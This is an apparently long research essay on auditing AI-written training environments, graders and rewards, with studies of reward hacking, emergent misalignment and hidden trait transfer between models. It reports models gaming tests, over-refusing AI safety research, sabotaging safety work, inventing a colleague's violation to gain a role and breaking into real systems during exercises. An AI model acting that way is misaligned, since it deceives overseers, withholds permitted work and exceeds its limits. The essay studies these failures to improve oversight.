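Sometimes a collection has a problem even though every item in it would pass inspection. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case. After the company released GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced much of the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style for users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers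 to the same problems that didn't. A reviewer who read one such answer and its score would have had no reason to object, because a single mention was harmless. The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI found the cause months later, after it had begun training GPT-5.5.

A more worrying preference could be just as faint. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, each of the 10,000 graders has a 52% chance of giving the more flattering one the higher mark. A reviewer who makes one such comparison in each of 300 environments might find that the flattering answer won 156 times. Unbiased graders would produce anything from about 133 to 167 wins by chance, so this result would not reveal the bias. A program that makes one comparison in all 10,000 environments would find about 5,200 wins, well outside the range of roughly 4,900 to 5,100 expected by chance. It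 would detect the preference only if someone had thought to test for flattery.

Faults can also come from the proportions of the training mix. Anthropic found that Claude was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets about safe behaviour, and fixed it by correcting the balance. Acceptance sampling cannot detect such a fault, because it judges each item good or bad on its own.

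### Where to spend the hours

If people can't read everything, the developer has to choose what they read, and one option is to review generators instead of environments. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 generators by hand. Each is a program that produces an unlimited number of problems, paired with another program that checks the answers. For Sudoku, the first program hides some cells of a completed grid, and the second checks an answer against the rules of the game. A reviewer who understands both programs knows something about every puzzle the first can produce. Spending a full working day on each of the 400 generators would take 3,200 hours, or under two person-years, however many problems they produce.

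This works because a fixed program does the checking. When a model writes a new grader for every task, the reviewer has no single checker to read. The reviewer also needs to check the settings. Zeng and colleagues raise a generator's difficulty whenever the model succeeds 90% of the time, with no upper limit, so training can reach problems unlike any the reviewer tried. This does little harm with Sudoku, whose rules stay the same, but a checker that only approximates the right answer could fail at higher levels. If an AI system also resets the generator after each round, as it did with the 24 numbers of the grid puzzles, someone has to review the settings again each time.

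Sampling by risk directs reviewers to the environments most likely to do damage. Anthropic scored its environments on whether they encouraged a model to pursue goals far beyond the immediate task, or to gain resources and influence as a means to a high reward. None scored highly, and staff who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing of concern. Even a mediocre score can help. If five of 10,000 environments are flawed, and each has an even chance of being among the 300 ranked riskiest, reviewing those 300 gives a 97% chance of finding at least one, compared with 14% for a random sample of 300. But a risk score reflects the dangers its designers had in mind, and an unexpected fault may rank near the bottom. Developers should keep some of the sample random, partly to find out how often that happens.

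Automatic checks can cover every environment, and they work very well for some well-defined faults. Redwood Research suggests testing for exposed reasoning by changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and seeing whether the reward changes. A person needs to read the attempt only if it does. Less definite faults require judgment. When Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue, but it was unreliable on some hacks in which the model completed only the part of the task that would be graded. Anthropic also had separate checks of environments before training, but it had not measured how well they worked.

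Even if a check catches 90% of flawed environments, most of its flags may be wrong. Suppose that an automatic check catches 90 of the 100 flawed environments and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound ones. Reviewers then face 585 flags, of which 495 are false alarms. Working through them takes 1,170 hours, far less than the 20,000 needed to review every environment. But someone who has dismissed five false alarms in a row may be quick to dismiss the sixth flag, and Anthropic found that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. If reviewers in the example wrongly dismissed one in five correct flags, 28 of the 100 flawed environments would remain, including the ten that the check missed.

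OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares AI agents and human engineers as reviewers of the same 731 public tasks, from a successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, labelled 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and labelled 249 as broken. The largest gap concerned tests that check too little of the requested work. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all 731 tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. In training, such tests would reward incomplete work, so the agents did worst on the fault that matters most for reward hacking. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the number of broken tasks among them is unknown.

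Reading the attempts that scored highest is a more direct way to find weak graders, because the model has already looked for holes. In the date library, a reviewer can see within a few lines that the attempt writes in the right answers for the tested dates. At ten minutes each, reading one top-scoring attempt from every environment would take about 1,700 hours, a twelfth of a full review. In February 2026, Anthropic found problems by watching a model's behaviour in training. It noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to satisfy a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

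A loophole that no attempt has used yet won't show up this way, though a more capable checkpoint may find it later. An overly strict grader won't show up either, because it gives correct attempts low scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found mostly overly strict graders because it started from tasks that a model kept failing. A developer therefore has to read some surprising failures as well as the surprising successes.

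Finally, a developer can test the finished model, which takes no more work for 10,000 environments than for ten. This can reveal habits that come from the whole mix of environments, like the goblins, but only in situations that the testers thought to create. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Its audits before release had found no signs of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It also searched the training for the source of one model's biased reasoning, and found no definite root cause.

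People can read very little of this material themselves, as the search for further incidents illustrates. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. The scan narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and the company found no other cases as severe. At one minute per record, a person would have needed 85 years to read the 9.2 million alone.

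### Money and attention

Full review costs little compared with training, even when it costs far more than making the environments. If we also assume that reviewers cost $100 an hour, reading all 10,000 environments costs $2 million, or $200 each. Buying that many tasks at the reported $200 to $2,000 each would cost $2 million to $20 million, and training on them would cost another $24 million, at about $2,400 of computing per task. Full review would therefore add about 8% to the computing bill. For environments that AI systems generate for less than a dollar, review costs hundreds of times as much as generation.

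Review can even pay for itself. If a flawed task wastes all the computing spent on it, and reviewers catch every flaw, a $200 review breaks even when one task in twelve is flawed. Under those assumptions, full review would have been worth the money at the rate of more than 10% that Anthropic flagged. At 1%, it would save only $240,000 of computing for $2 million of work, so it would have to be justified by preventing the bad habits that flawed tasks can teach.

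Money is unlikely to be the tighter limit at the largest companies. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. One percent of that would pay for five full reviews of the example collection.

A researcher told Barber and Denain that it is not easy to find people to oversee the construction of environments. Other interviewees said that writing good tasks takes knowledge of the field and long experience of how current models behave. A reviewer presumably needs both, along with enough programming skill to read the grader. Few people have all three for biology or accounting. Reviewers' hours also can't simply be added up, because a reviewer who is good at spotting weak tests in a software project may be useless on a laboratory protocol.

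A company can reassign people in an emergency. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The same number of people, if qualified, could do the 20,000 hours of review in less than a month, but few companies could repeat that for every new collection. The alternative is to train on fewer environments until the reviewers catch up. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for human review at the end of August.

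## Experiments in which models write environments and rewards

A reviewer has more to read when people let the AI system write programs than when they let it only adjust settings. Someone has to understand the programs, whereas a short table of numbers can describe a whole round of training in which the system only adjusted settings. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover both arrangements, and in a few of them a model also supplied part of the reward.

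### Twenty-four numbers

The grid-puzzle experiment by Chen and colleagues is the clearest example of an AI system that adjusts settings. A small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained in three rounds. The first round's settings were random. Before each of the other two, the model set 24 numbers that controlled the make-up of its next 4,000 puzzles.

The training puzzles had two agents on the grid. The final test used three, four or five, to see whether the skill carried over. The share of valid answers was:

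| Agents in the puzzle | No training | One random configuration | Untrained model chose the settings | Model in training chose the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 14.8% | 40.4% | 45.2% | 51.7% |
| Four | 3.4% | 26.7% | 27.6% | 33.1% |
| Five | 1.4% | 15.1% | 16.0% | 18.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training itself rather than from the redesign. On three-agent puzzles, training with a random configuration accounts for 26 of the 37 points gained, and redesign for the other 11. The three-agent test has 1,200 puzzles, so luck in the choice of puzzles can't explain the 11-point gap, but luck in the single random configuration could explain some of it. None of the baselines used settings tuned by a person, so the experiment can't show whether the model designs training better than an engineer would. The paper describes its small model as a better environment designer than GPT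 and Gemini models, but in the results tables those larger models appear to be solving puzzles, not designing environments.

For oversight, the record of decisions matters more than the score. In its second redesign, the model changed the share of puzzles for only two of the eight grid sizes. It raised the 7×7 grids from 15% to 17.5% and cut the 10×10 grids from 5% to 3% (from about 200 puzzles to 120). An engineer can easily see from these changes that the model was practising less on the grids it mostly failed and more on slightly smaller ones. A reviewer could also have caught a bad decision by the untrained model, which first gave the entire budget to the four smallest sizes, without opening any puzzles.

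The settings stay readable partly because there are few of them. Each one also has a known meaning and a limited range (holes can never cover more than half the grid, for instance), and an engineer can generate sample puzzles from a proposed configuration before training on them. The reward stays the same whatever the model chooses. People wrote it, and some of their choices are debatable. A valid answer earns up to 1 point for accuracy, depending on how close it comes to the best solution, and a very long answer loses up to 1 point for length. Early in training the two parts count equally, so a perfect answer of more than 4,096 tokens scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same as a short wrong one. But the formula is only a few lines long, so anyone can read and question that choice, and the model can't alter it.

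A reviewer can understand the settings and still be unable to predict their effects. In one variant of the experiment, the model raised the density of holes on small grids that it already handled well, and its performance on them fell. A reviewer who saw only the settings would have had no reason to expect the drop.

Chen and colleagues also tested what the designing model needs to know. When they told it the training algorithm and the reward formula, its three-agent score dropped to 38.8%, below the random configuration. It did best when it knew only the round number, its results and its past settings. Withholding the reward formula therefore did no harm in this experiment, though a more capable model might make better use of the information. In another variant, the model wrote a short summary of its reasoning for use in the next round, then followed that summary over the new failure data.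 People who oversee training through AI-written summaries would be relying on the same kind of text that misled the model.

### From settings to programs

A model that chooses settings can only vary what people have already built. The grid model can increase the number of holes, but it would have to write code to create a task that doesn't use grids.

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to design environments and rewards. The environments were meant for comparing agents rather than training them, but the design problem is much the same. The model expands a short theme into a detailed description, then turns that into a structured file of rules and rewards. Coding agents then write the environment, along with a level generator and a validator that estimates the highest possible score, and have up to 40 rounds to repair their errors. An environment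 passes if it runs without crashing, produces valid levels, and doesn't consistently give a weaker model higher rewards than a stronger one. Generation cost $4.12 per environment on average.

A model wrote all 100 themes, and a person reviewed 25 of them before any coding began. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Themes | Started | Ran | Produced valid levels | Passed the comparison of models |
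|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 75 | 66 | 64 | 45 (60%) |
| Human review | 25 | 24 | 23 | 20 (80%) |

The evidence that human review adds 20 points is weak. Only 25 themes were reviewed, so each one is worth four points. If review made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, nearly one time in ten. The researchers also don't say how they decided which themes went to a person. The comparison overstates the benefit if the reviewer got themes that were easier to define, and understates it if the reviewer got the vaguest ones.

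The reviewer didn't check any code, either. They read the theme, noted what was vague or contradictory and wrote instructions, and the model rewrote the theme. One theme began as a paragraph about escaping from a dream through strange rooms. The rewritten version specified the number of rooms, what each coloured door did, a limit of 40 steps and a reward of 1 for reaching the portal with the key. So if the gain is real, it shows the value of a clear specification. That would help a developer with few reviewers, because a page of rules takes far less time to read than the 471 lines of code in an average environment from the final collection. The reviewed page still has an inconsistency, since it gives every room at least one door but ends the game if the agent enters a room with no exits.

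An environment can pass the automatic checks without rewarding the right thing. A stronger model may also be better at finding loopholes, so an environment with an exploitable grader could easily pass the comparison between stronger and weaker models. Agents sometimes scored above 100% because the validators had only estimated the maximum score.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that their generator had probably made the environments with misleading descriptions simpler in other ways, which nobody had asked for. In 8 of the 36 environments they chose for their final collection, the descriptions mislead on purpose, so that poison restores health, for example. Seven models averaged 40.7% on these and 34.9% on the others, even though misleading wording makes a task harder. When the researchers reversed only the wording of ordinary environments and kept the rules, scores fell by 68.8%. Detecting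 the difference took this separate experiment, whereas the density of holes would have shown whether the grid model had made some of its puzzles easier.

### Why one team built 400 environments by hand

Zeng and colleagues first tried to have leading models build their environments, then decided to build them themselves. They found three things hard to get without people: instructions with only one meaning, a generator that efficiently produces valid and varied problems, and a checker that handles the many forms an answer can take.

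The question, the generator and the checker can all go wrong, even in a task as simple as counting days. The answer to "How many days are there from 1 March to 3 March?" could be two or three. A badly written generator might produce 31 April, or almost never pick an interval that contains a leap day. A checker has to accept both "366" and "366 days", and reject an answer that hedges by listing 365, 366 and 367.

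Models also struggled to invent problems that are much easier to check than to solve. One of the hand-built environments differentiates a function and gives the model the result to integrate, so the environment never has to integrate anything itself. Its checker must still accept any correct antiderivative. If the problem is to integrate 2 sin *x* cos *x*, then sin² *x* and −cos² *x* are both correct because they differ by a constant, but a checker that accepted only the original function would reject one of them.

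Training on all 400 environments raised a small model's average on six reasoning tests by 3.37 points, while continuing its original training raised it by only 0.49 points despite using more than three times as much computing. In separate runs with 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, models trained on more environments consistently did better on 50 environments they had never practised on. These results are a good argument for having many environments, and therefore for automating their construction. Zeng and colleagues describe their attempt at automation as a preliminary exploration and give no failure rate, so it is weak evidence about what models could do even at the time.

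Models can now write useful training environments, as DeepSeek's production pipeline suggests. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled example. An AI agent compares a model's successful and failed attempts at a benchmark and identifies skills missing from the failures. It keeps a skill if its absence accounts for at least 10% of the failures and is at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes. For each remaining skill, another agent writes a complete environment, including the task generator, rules and grader. For a customer-service skill, the grader might compare the final state of a database with a solution that the generator produced along with the task.

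After the model practised in these environments, its score rose by 15.3 points to 48.2% on a customer-service benchmark, and by 15 points to 41% on SWE-bench Verified. Other people wrote both benchmarks, so the agent that wrote the environments did not write the tests. But the scores don't measure how many of the generated tasks were ambiguous or how many graders were flawed. Training can work even with a fair number of bad tasks, so these results show that Zeng and colleagues' problem no longer prevents useful training, but not whether anyone has solved it.

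Kang and colleagues needed only two to four environments per benchmark to get these gains, so even free-form code can be short enough for a person to read in full.

### Rewards as diagrams

Rewards can also take a form between a table of settings and an ordinary program. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had models write "reward machines", diagrams of the stages in a task with a reward for reaching each new stage. For a task in which an agent must find a key, open a door, find a second key behind it and open a second door, the diagram lists those stages in order. Short programs called labelling functions check whether each event has happened, such as the agent picking up the key.

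A pair of models drafts and criticises each reward machine over several rounds, and a person may then approve it or ask for corrections. The researchers call this optional human step a trade-off, because it can improve the result but requires someone who can check it. In their largest test, open models of various sizes wrote reward machines for 1,000 tasks, and another language model, rather than a person, judged whether they were correct. Larger models did better. But the judge, Qwen3-30B, belongs to the same family as one of the best writers, Qwen3-32B, and the two may make similar mistakes. The scores measure agreement with the judge, so converting them into a rate of correct rewards would require knowing how often the judge is right.

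The training experiments in the same paper are more convincing. Agents trained on machines written by GPT-4o solved three long tasks on which every other method made no progress. In these tasks the environment gives its own reward for finishing, and training adds the machine's rewards to it:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{environment}} + R_{\text{machine}}$$

The original measure gave the researchers an independent test of whether the machines worked, because an agent that collected a machine's rewards without finishing the task would have scored badly on it. They had no such test for the 1,000 judged specifications.

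Diagrams are easier to read than code, but they can give a reviewer false confidence. One of the models, Mistral-Small, was better at producing valid diagrams than correct labelling functions. A reviewer who approves the stages without reading the code would miss a labelling function that fires when the agent is merely standing next to the key.

### Rewards that come from another model

In all these experiments, a program eventually computed the reward, even if a model had written it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, went further and let three things change during training: the model that learns, a second model that judges each step of its attempts, and the tasks. With their default settings, step *i* of an attempt receives

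$$R_i = O + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} S_{ij}$$

where $O$ is +1 if the attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails, and each $S_{ij}$ is one of three judgments of the step, again +1 or −1. If an attempt succeeds but two of the three judgments go against a step, the step gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If an attempt fails and all three judgments favour the step, it gets −1 + 1 = 0. The judge can therefore shrink a reward to nothing but can't turn a failure into a positive one.

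The judge learns from the same numbers. The reward for each judgment is $R_i \times S_{ij}$, so in the first example the favourable judgment receives +2/3 and each unfavourable judgment receives −2/3. Training makes the judge more likely to approve steps that appear in successful attempts. In the experiments with computer tasks, human-written scripts determined which attempts had succeeded, so people's definition of success influenced the training of both models.

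A language model rewrote tasks to make them harder when the learner succeeded more than 80% of the time, and easier when it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues accepted a new task only if the learner's success rate moved in the intended direction and was within those limits. They then gave a much stronger model 16 attempts at each accepted task, and it solved between 94.2% and 96.7% of them at least once. This is good evidence that most of the tasks were possible but, as with DeepSeek's one-in-100 filter, not that the graders were right.

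On 230 computer tasks, the model's success rate rose from 40.4% to 48.3% with a fixed judge and fixed tasks, to 49.6% when the judge also learned, and to 52.1% when the tasks changed as well. The last two gains are about three and six tasks, so they are fairly weak evidence. Letting the judge learn and then changing the tasks helped more on text-based household tasks, where success rose from 51.1% to 55.6% and then to 60.2%.

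In one run the researchers dropped the scripts and trained the model only on the judge's judgments. This model did better than one trained only on the scripts' verdicts. Of these experiments, this run came closest to removing the human standard from training. The standard still influenced training indirectly, because the judge had already learned from the scripts' verdicts, and the scripts still scored the final test.

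A judge like this may not stay reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when training relies on predictions. They trained a model to propose changes to how other language models learn, such as a different optimizer (the rule that updates a model's parameters). Testing each proposal properly means training a model, and they estimated that 25,600 such tests would cost more than $16 million. Instead, they rewarded each proposal according to how much a second model, GPT-6 Sol, predicted it would help. GPT-6 Sol based its predictions on the results of 100 real experiments, which were included in its prompt.

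At first, the predictor correctly picked the more helpful of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end of an extended run, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, which is worse than chance. The predictor and its 100 experiments had stayed the same, but training had steered the proposing model towards whatever the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor rated one optimizer change as an improvement, but the change did harm in a real test. Its share of the proposals for one family of models rose from 30% to 79%.

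Lin and colleagues fixed most of the problem with a few real tests. Three times during training, they ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to its prompt. The share of that harmful optimizer change fell to 8% after the first round of tests, and in a longer run with a fourth round, the predictor's accuracy stayed at or above 61%. By the end of the standard run, they had tested about 100 of roughly 24,600 proposals, or 0.4%. When they tested randomly chosen proposals instead, the proposing model's average gain was about a third smaller. A small number of real tests can thus keep a model-based reward useful if people test the proposals that currently score highest and repeat the tests as training continues.

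The improved models in this experiment were scored on how well they predicted unseen text, which a computer can measure exactly. A test of whether a curriculum makes a model more honest would be much harder to define, and nobody can recalibrate a predictor against a result they can't measure.

### How often graders are faulty

Several audits in 2026 counted bad graders in public collections of tasks and found some too strict and others too lenient. Most of these collections are used to test models, but training environments use the same kinds of graders.

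OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that 35.5% had tests that were too strict, because they required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In one task, the tests required a new function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the benchmark's successor, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro.

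Other audits looked for lenient graders. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers asked three leading models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 of them, or 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which developers commonly use to compare their best models, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks. Because the models were trying to cheat, these figures measure how many graders can be fooled, not how often they would be fooled in ordinary training. Repairing a grader doesn't always help for long, since closing one loophole can leave others open in the same task. An earlier audit, cited in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), found loopholes in 323 of 1,968 similar tasks, or 16%.

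*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) collects results from other kinds of tasks. In five computer-use benchmarks, 15.3% of a sample of 150 failing verdicts were wrong, and the auditors didn't check passing verdicts. The official checker of KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics chips, missed 16.9% of the faults that researchers had demonstrated in submitted code.

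There is less evidence on graders that models wrote. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a study called SWEPatchTest found that only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct repairs and rejected incorrect ones. Meeting both conditions is much harder than meeting only one, because a suite with no real tests accepts every correct repair and a suite that always fails rejects every incorrect one.

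| Material | Who wrote the tasks or graders | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | People, with expert screening | Known serious faults | at least 16% of 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | People wrote the underlying tests | Broken tasks | about 30% of 731 |
| Command-line tasks | Several collections | Tasks that a model could pass by cheating | 22% of 1,860 |
| *AutoEnv*, no human review | A model | Environments that failed automatic checks | 40% of 75 |
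| *RLAnything*, accepted tasks | A model, with automatic filtering | Tasks that a stronger model never solved | 3.3% to 5.8% |
| SWEPatchTest | Models | Test suites that failed at least one of two conditions | about 91% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because they measure different faults in material at different stages of checking. The 16% for SWE-bench Verified is the fault rate after experts had cut 1,699 problems to 500. Only 418 of the original problems, about 25%, passed that screening and had no fault found in the later audit. The fairer comparison with the model-written suites is therefore roughly 25% usable against 9%. Even that is rough, because the SWE-bench reviewers also rejected problems for unclear descriptions and may have discarded some good ones. Models probably wrote worse tests than professional programmers did, but by much less than the fault rates of 16% and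 91% suggest. The 9% will also soon be out of date as models improve.

Researchers could easily set up a direct comparison by giving people and current models the same bug reports, having both write tests, and running all the tests on the same sets of correct and incorrect repairs. They could then add a human reviewer to a random half of each group, which would also answer the question that *AutoEnv* left open.

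Some developers look for faults during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run with 147 environments in which the developers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions every one to three days. Programs searched the records for signs of faults, such as an attempt to read the grader's files or a large cluster of sessions with the same score, which usually meant that a fixed answer was earning partial credit. The developers also took the three best sessions from each environment (441 per audit, under 5% of even the smallest batch), reconstructed the work that the grader had scored, and checked what it really did.

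## What a curriculum passes on, and drift over generations

Experiments since 2025 have found that a model rewarded for cheating in training can learn much more than how to exploit one faulty grader, which makes the damage harder to contain. A model can also take on another model's preferences from data in which no reader would find them. If the model then writes tasks for its successor, either change could reach the next generation.

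People use the word "drift" for three processes. Accumulated accident is the build-up of small errors, such as a test that a generator accidentally left out. Inheritance occurs when a successor takes on traits of the model that wrote or scored its training. Deliberate steering would occur if a model shaped its successor's training to serve its own aims.

A remedy for one process may not affect another. A model that tends to write long explanations might write graders for the date library that give higher scores to long explanations. A developer could remove that bias by having an unrelated model write the graders, but that model might still omit tests for leap years.

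### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They first taught models a few ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem, some through the prompt and others through synthetic documents (invented articles and blog posts). They then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training in which these tricks worked.

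*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that after the models learned to cheat, they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces broad misconduct. Jose and Stastny presume that models learn from human-written text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other.

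Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three remedies worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, adding safety training that covered a wide variety of situations, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a line to the training prompt that says cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer conflicts with what people asked for, and the misconduct doesn't spread to other behavior.

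The study shows what can follow once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often models would learn to cheat unaided, since the researchers supplied the tricks. It also used a private model and private environments. Three teams have since run similar experiments on open models, including Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI):

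| Study | Models | Source of the tricks | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Prompt or synthetic documents | Strong on every test |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes of each | Prompt, synthetic documents or both | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | The models found them in training | Almost none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt or synthetic documents | Clear |

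All three teams got models to cheat reliably, but they disagree about what other misconduct came with it. In one of Golechha and colleagues' tests, a model working for a trading firm can gain a larger role by inventing a violation by a human colleague. After learning to cheat, a small Olmo model did this in 65% of trials, while a model from a second run that differed only in its random seed did it in 39%. The two models' average scores across all the tests were only 12.8% and 10%, and some other models that cheated showed hardly any wider misconduct.

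Yudelson and Ivanov tried hard to produce misaligned models and failed. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, yet it scored about zero for misalignment on the six tests from Anthropic's study. When they added a prompt that described cheating as unsafe and unacceptable, the model soon went back to cheating but didn't become worse in other ways. Their best guess is that it had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. They used a wider variety of environments than Golechha and colleagues, which may have made it harder for the model to learn a single habit. But they doubt this explains the difference from Anthropic's result, since Anthropic's production environments were probably at least as varied. They also concede their training may have been too weak.

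If the researchers are right about the collection of tricks, a large and varied curriculum might be safer in this respect than a narrow one, but it would be unwise to rely on that yet. Both of their models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate insecure code, so the models were capable of it.

Jose and Stastny's result is closest to Anthropic's. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a model could earn the reward only by cheating. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat. It stayed low in control runs with the loopholes closed and in runs with inoculation prompting.

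They then tested whether a developer could inoculate a model by first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weak spots in their environments. The model seemed to accept this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and rated its own cheating more favourably. But after the same reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. What a model says about its values can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it. A developer who interviews one generation before using it to train the next could easily be misled.

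In a second experiment in the same paper, Jose and Stastny wrote documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Training a model on the documents alone did not substantially change how it answered ethical questions, and neither did training it only in environments where it learned to cheat. Training on both shifted its answers markedly towards judging actions by their consequences. A reviewer who examined the documents and environments separately, or tested a model trained on only one of them, would have had no warning of this shift.

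*Countdown-Code* (2026) finds that cheating that a model picks up before reinforcement learning can lead to extreme cheating during it, even in otherwise weak models. Cheating could plausibly pass from one generation to the next this way. If an older model writes example solutions for a newer one, and a few of them involve cheating, the newer model starts reinforcement learning with the habit.

All of this applies to environments written by people too, but AI-written ones come in large numbers, and the audits described above found many exploitable graders. Developers who repeatedly fix hackable environments may leave the harder-to-catch hacks untouched and end up with models that hack in more complex ways. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists this possibility as an open research question and reports no known earlier work on it.

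### Traits in unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, July 2025) reported that a model can pass on a trait through training data that doesn't refer to it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) explains the method and repeats part of it. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and ask it for something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait, then train a "student", another copy of the same original model, to imitate the lists. The student names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control student trained on lists from a model without the trait. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment in this way, and used computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

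The replication confirmed the effect, and some of the changes were large. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, one student named Trump as its favourite politician in 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% in the control. Inspecting the data would not have revealed the teacher's preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the number lists of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

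The effect is also unreliable. It was strong in a Qwen model, weaker in one of Google's Gemma models and almost absent in a model from the French company Mistral. Even in the Qwen model, students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Lists of chess moves also passed on traits, though generally less well than numbers did.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student only if both started from the same base model or from models that behaved very similarly. Successive checkpoints of one model easily meet this condition, so a model that writes material for its own next round of training is the most exposed to this kind of transfer. A new generation that a developer trains from scratch is less exposed. However, the limit may be partly specific to number lists. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo,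 Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which ordinary text carried a trait between models with different architectures.

The other limit concerns the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect appears only with low-rank fine-tuning and disappears when training updates all of a model's parameters. Low-rank fine-tuning uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. If the finding holds generally, a developer could avoid much of the problem by choosing a different training method.

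### From text to scores

In all of these experiments on subliminal learning, the student learned by imitating text the teacher had written. In reinforcement learning, the student would receive only scores for its own attempts, which seem to offer little way to pass on a hidden preference.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether scores alone can pass on a preference. A small student model wrote eight lists of numbers or made-up words for each prompt. The judge, a copy of the same model instructed to love elephants, for example, scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The researchers used these scores to train the student for 80 updates with GRPO, the rule from the date-library example. They repeated the run with a judge instructed to love tigers, keeping everything else the same, and compared the two students' preferences.

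The researchers tried 46 combinations of student, animals, type of list and way of giving the judge its preference. In 17 of them, the students' preferences reliably moved towards those of their judges. The shifts were tiny. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, enough to turn even odds into roughly 52 to 48. But there is good evidence that the judges' preferences caused them. When the researchers took two of the combinations and removed only the part of the score on which the two judges disagreed, the preference no longer passed on, though the students changed as much as before in other respects.

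The carriers were fairly mundane. Judges gave slightly higher scores to made-up words that shared letters with their favourite animal's name. They also scored either larger or smaller numbers slightly higher, depending on the animal. Under GRPO, even a slight bias can change which of the eight attempts training reinforces.

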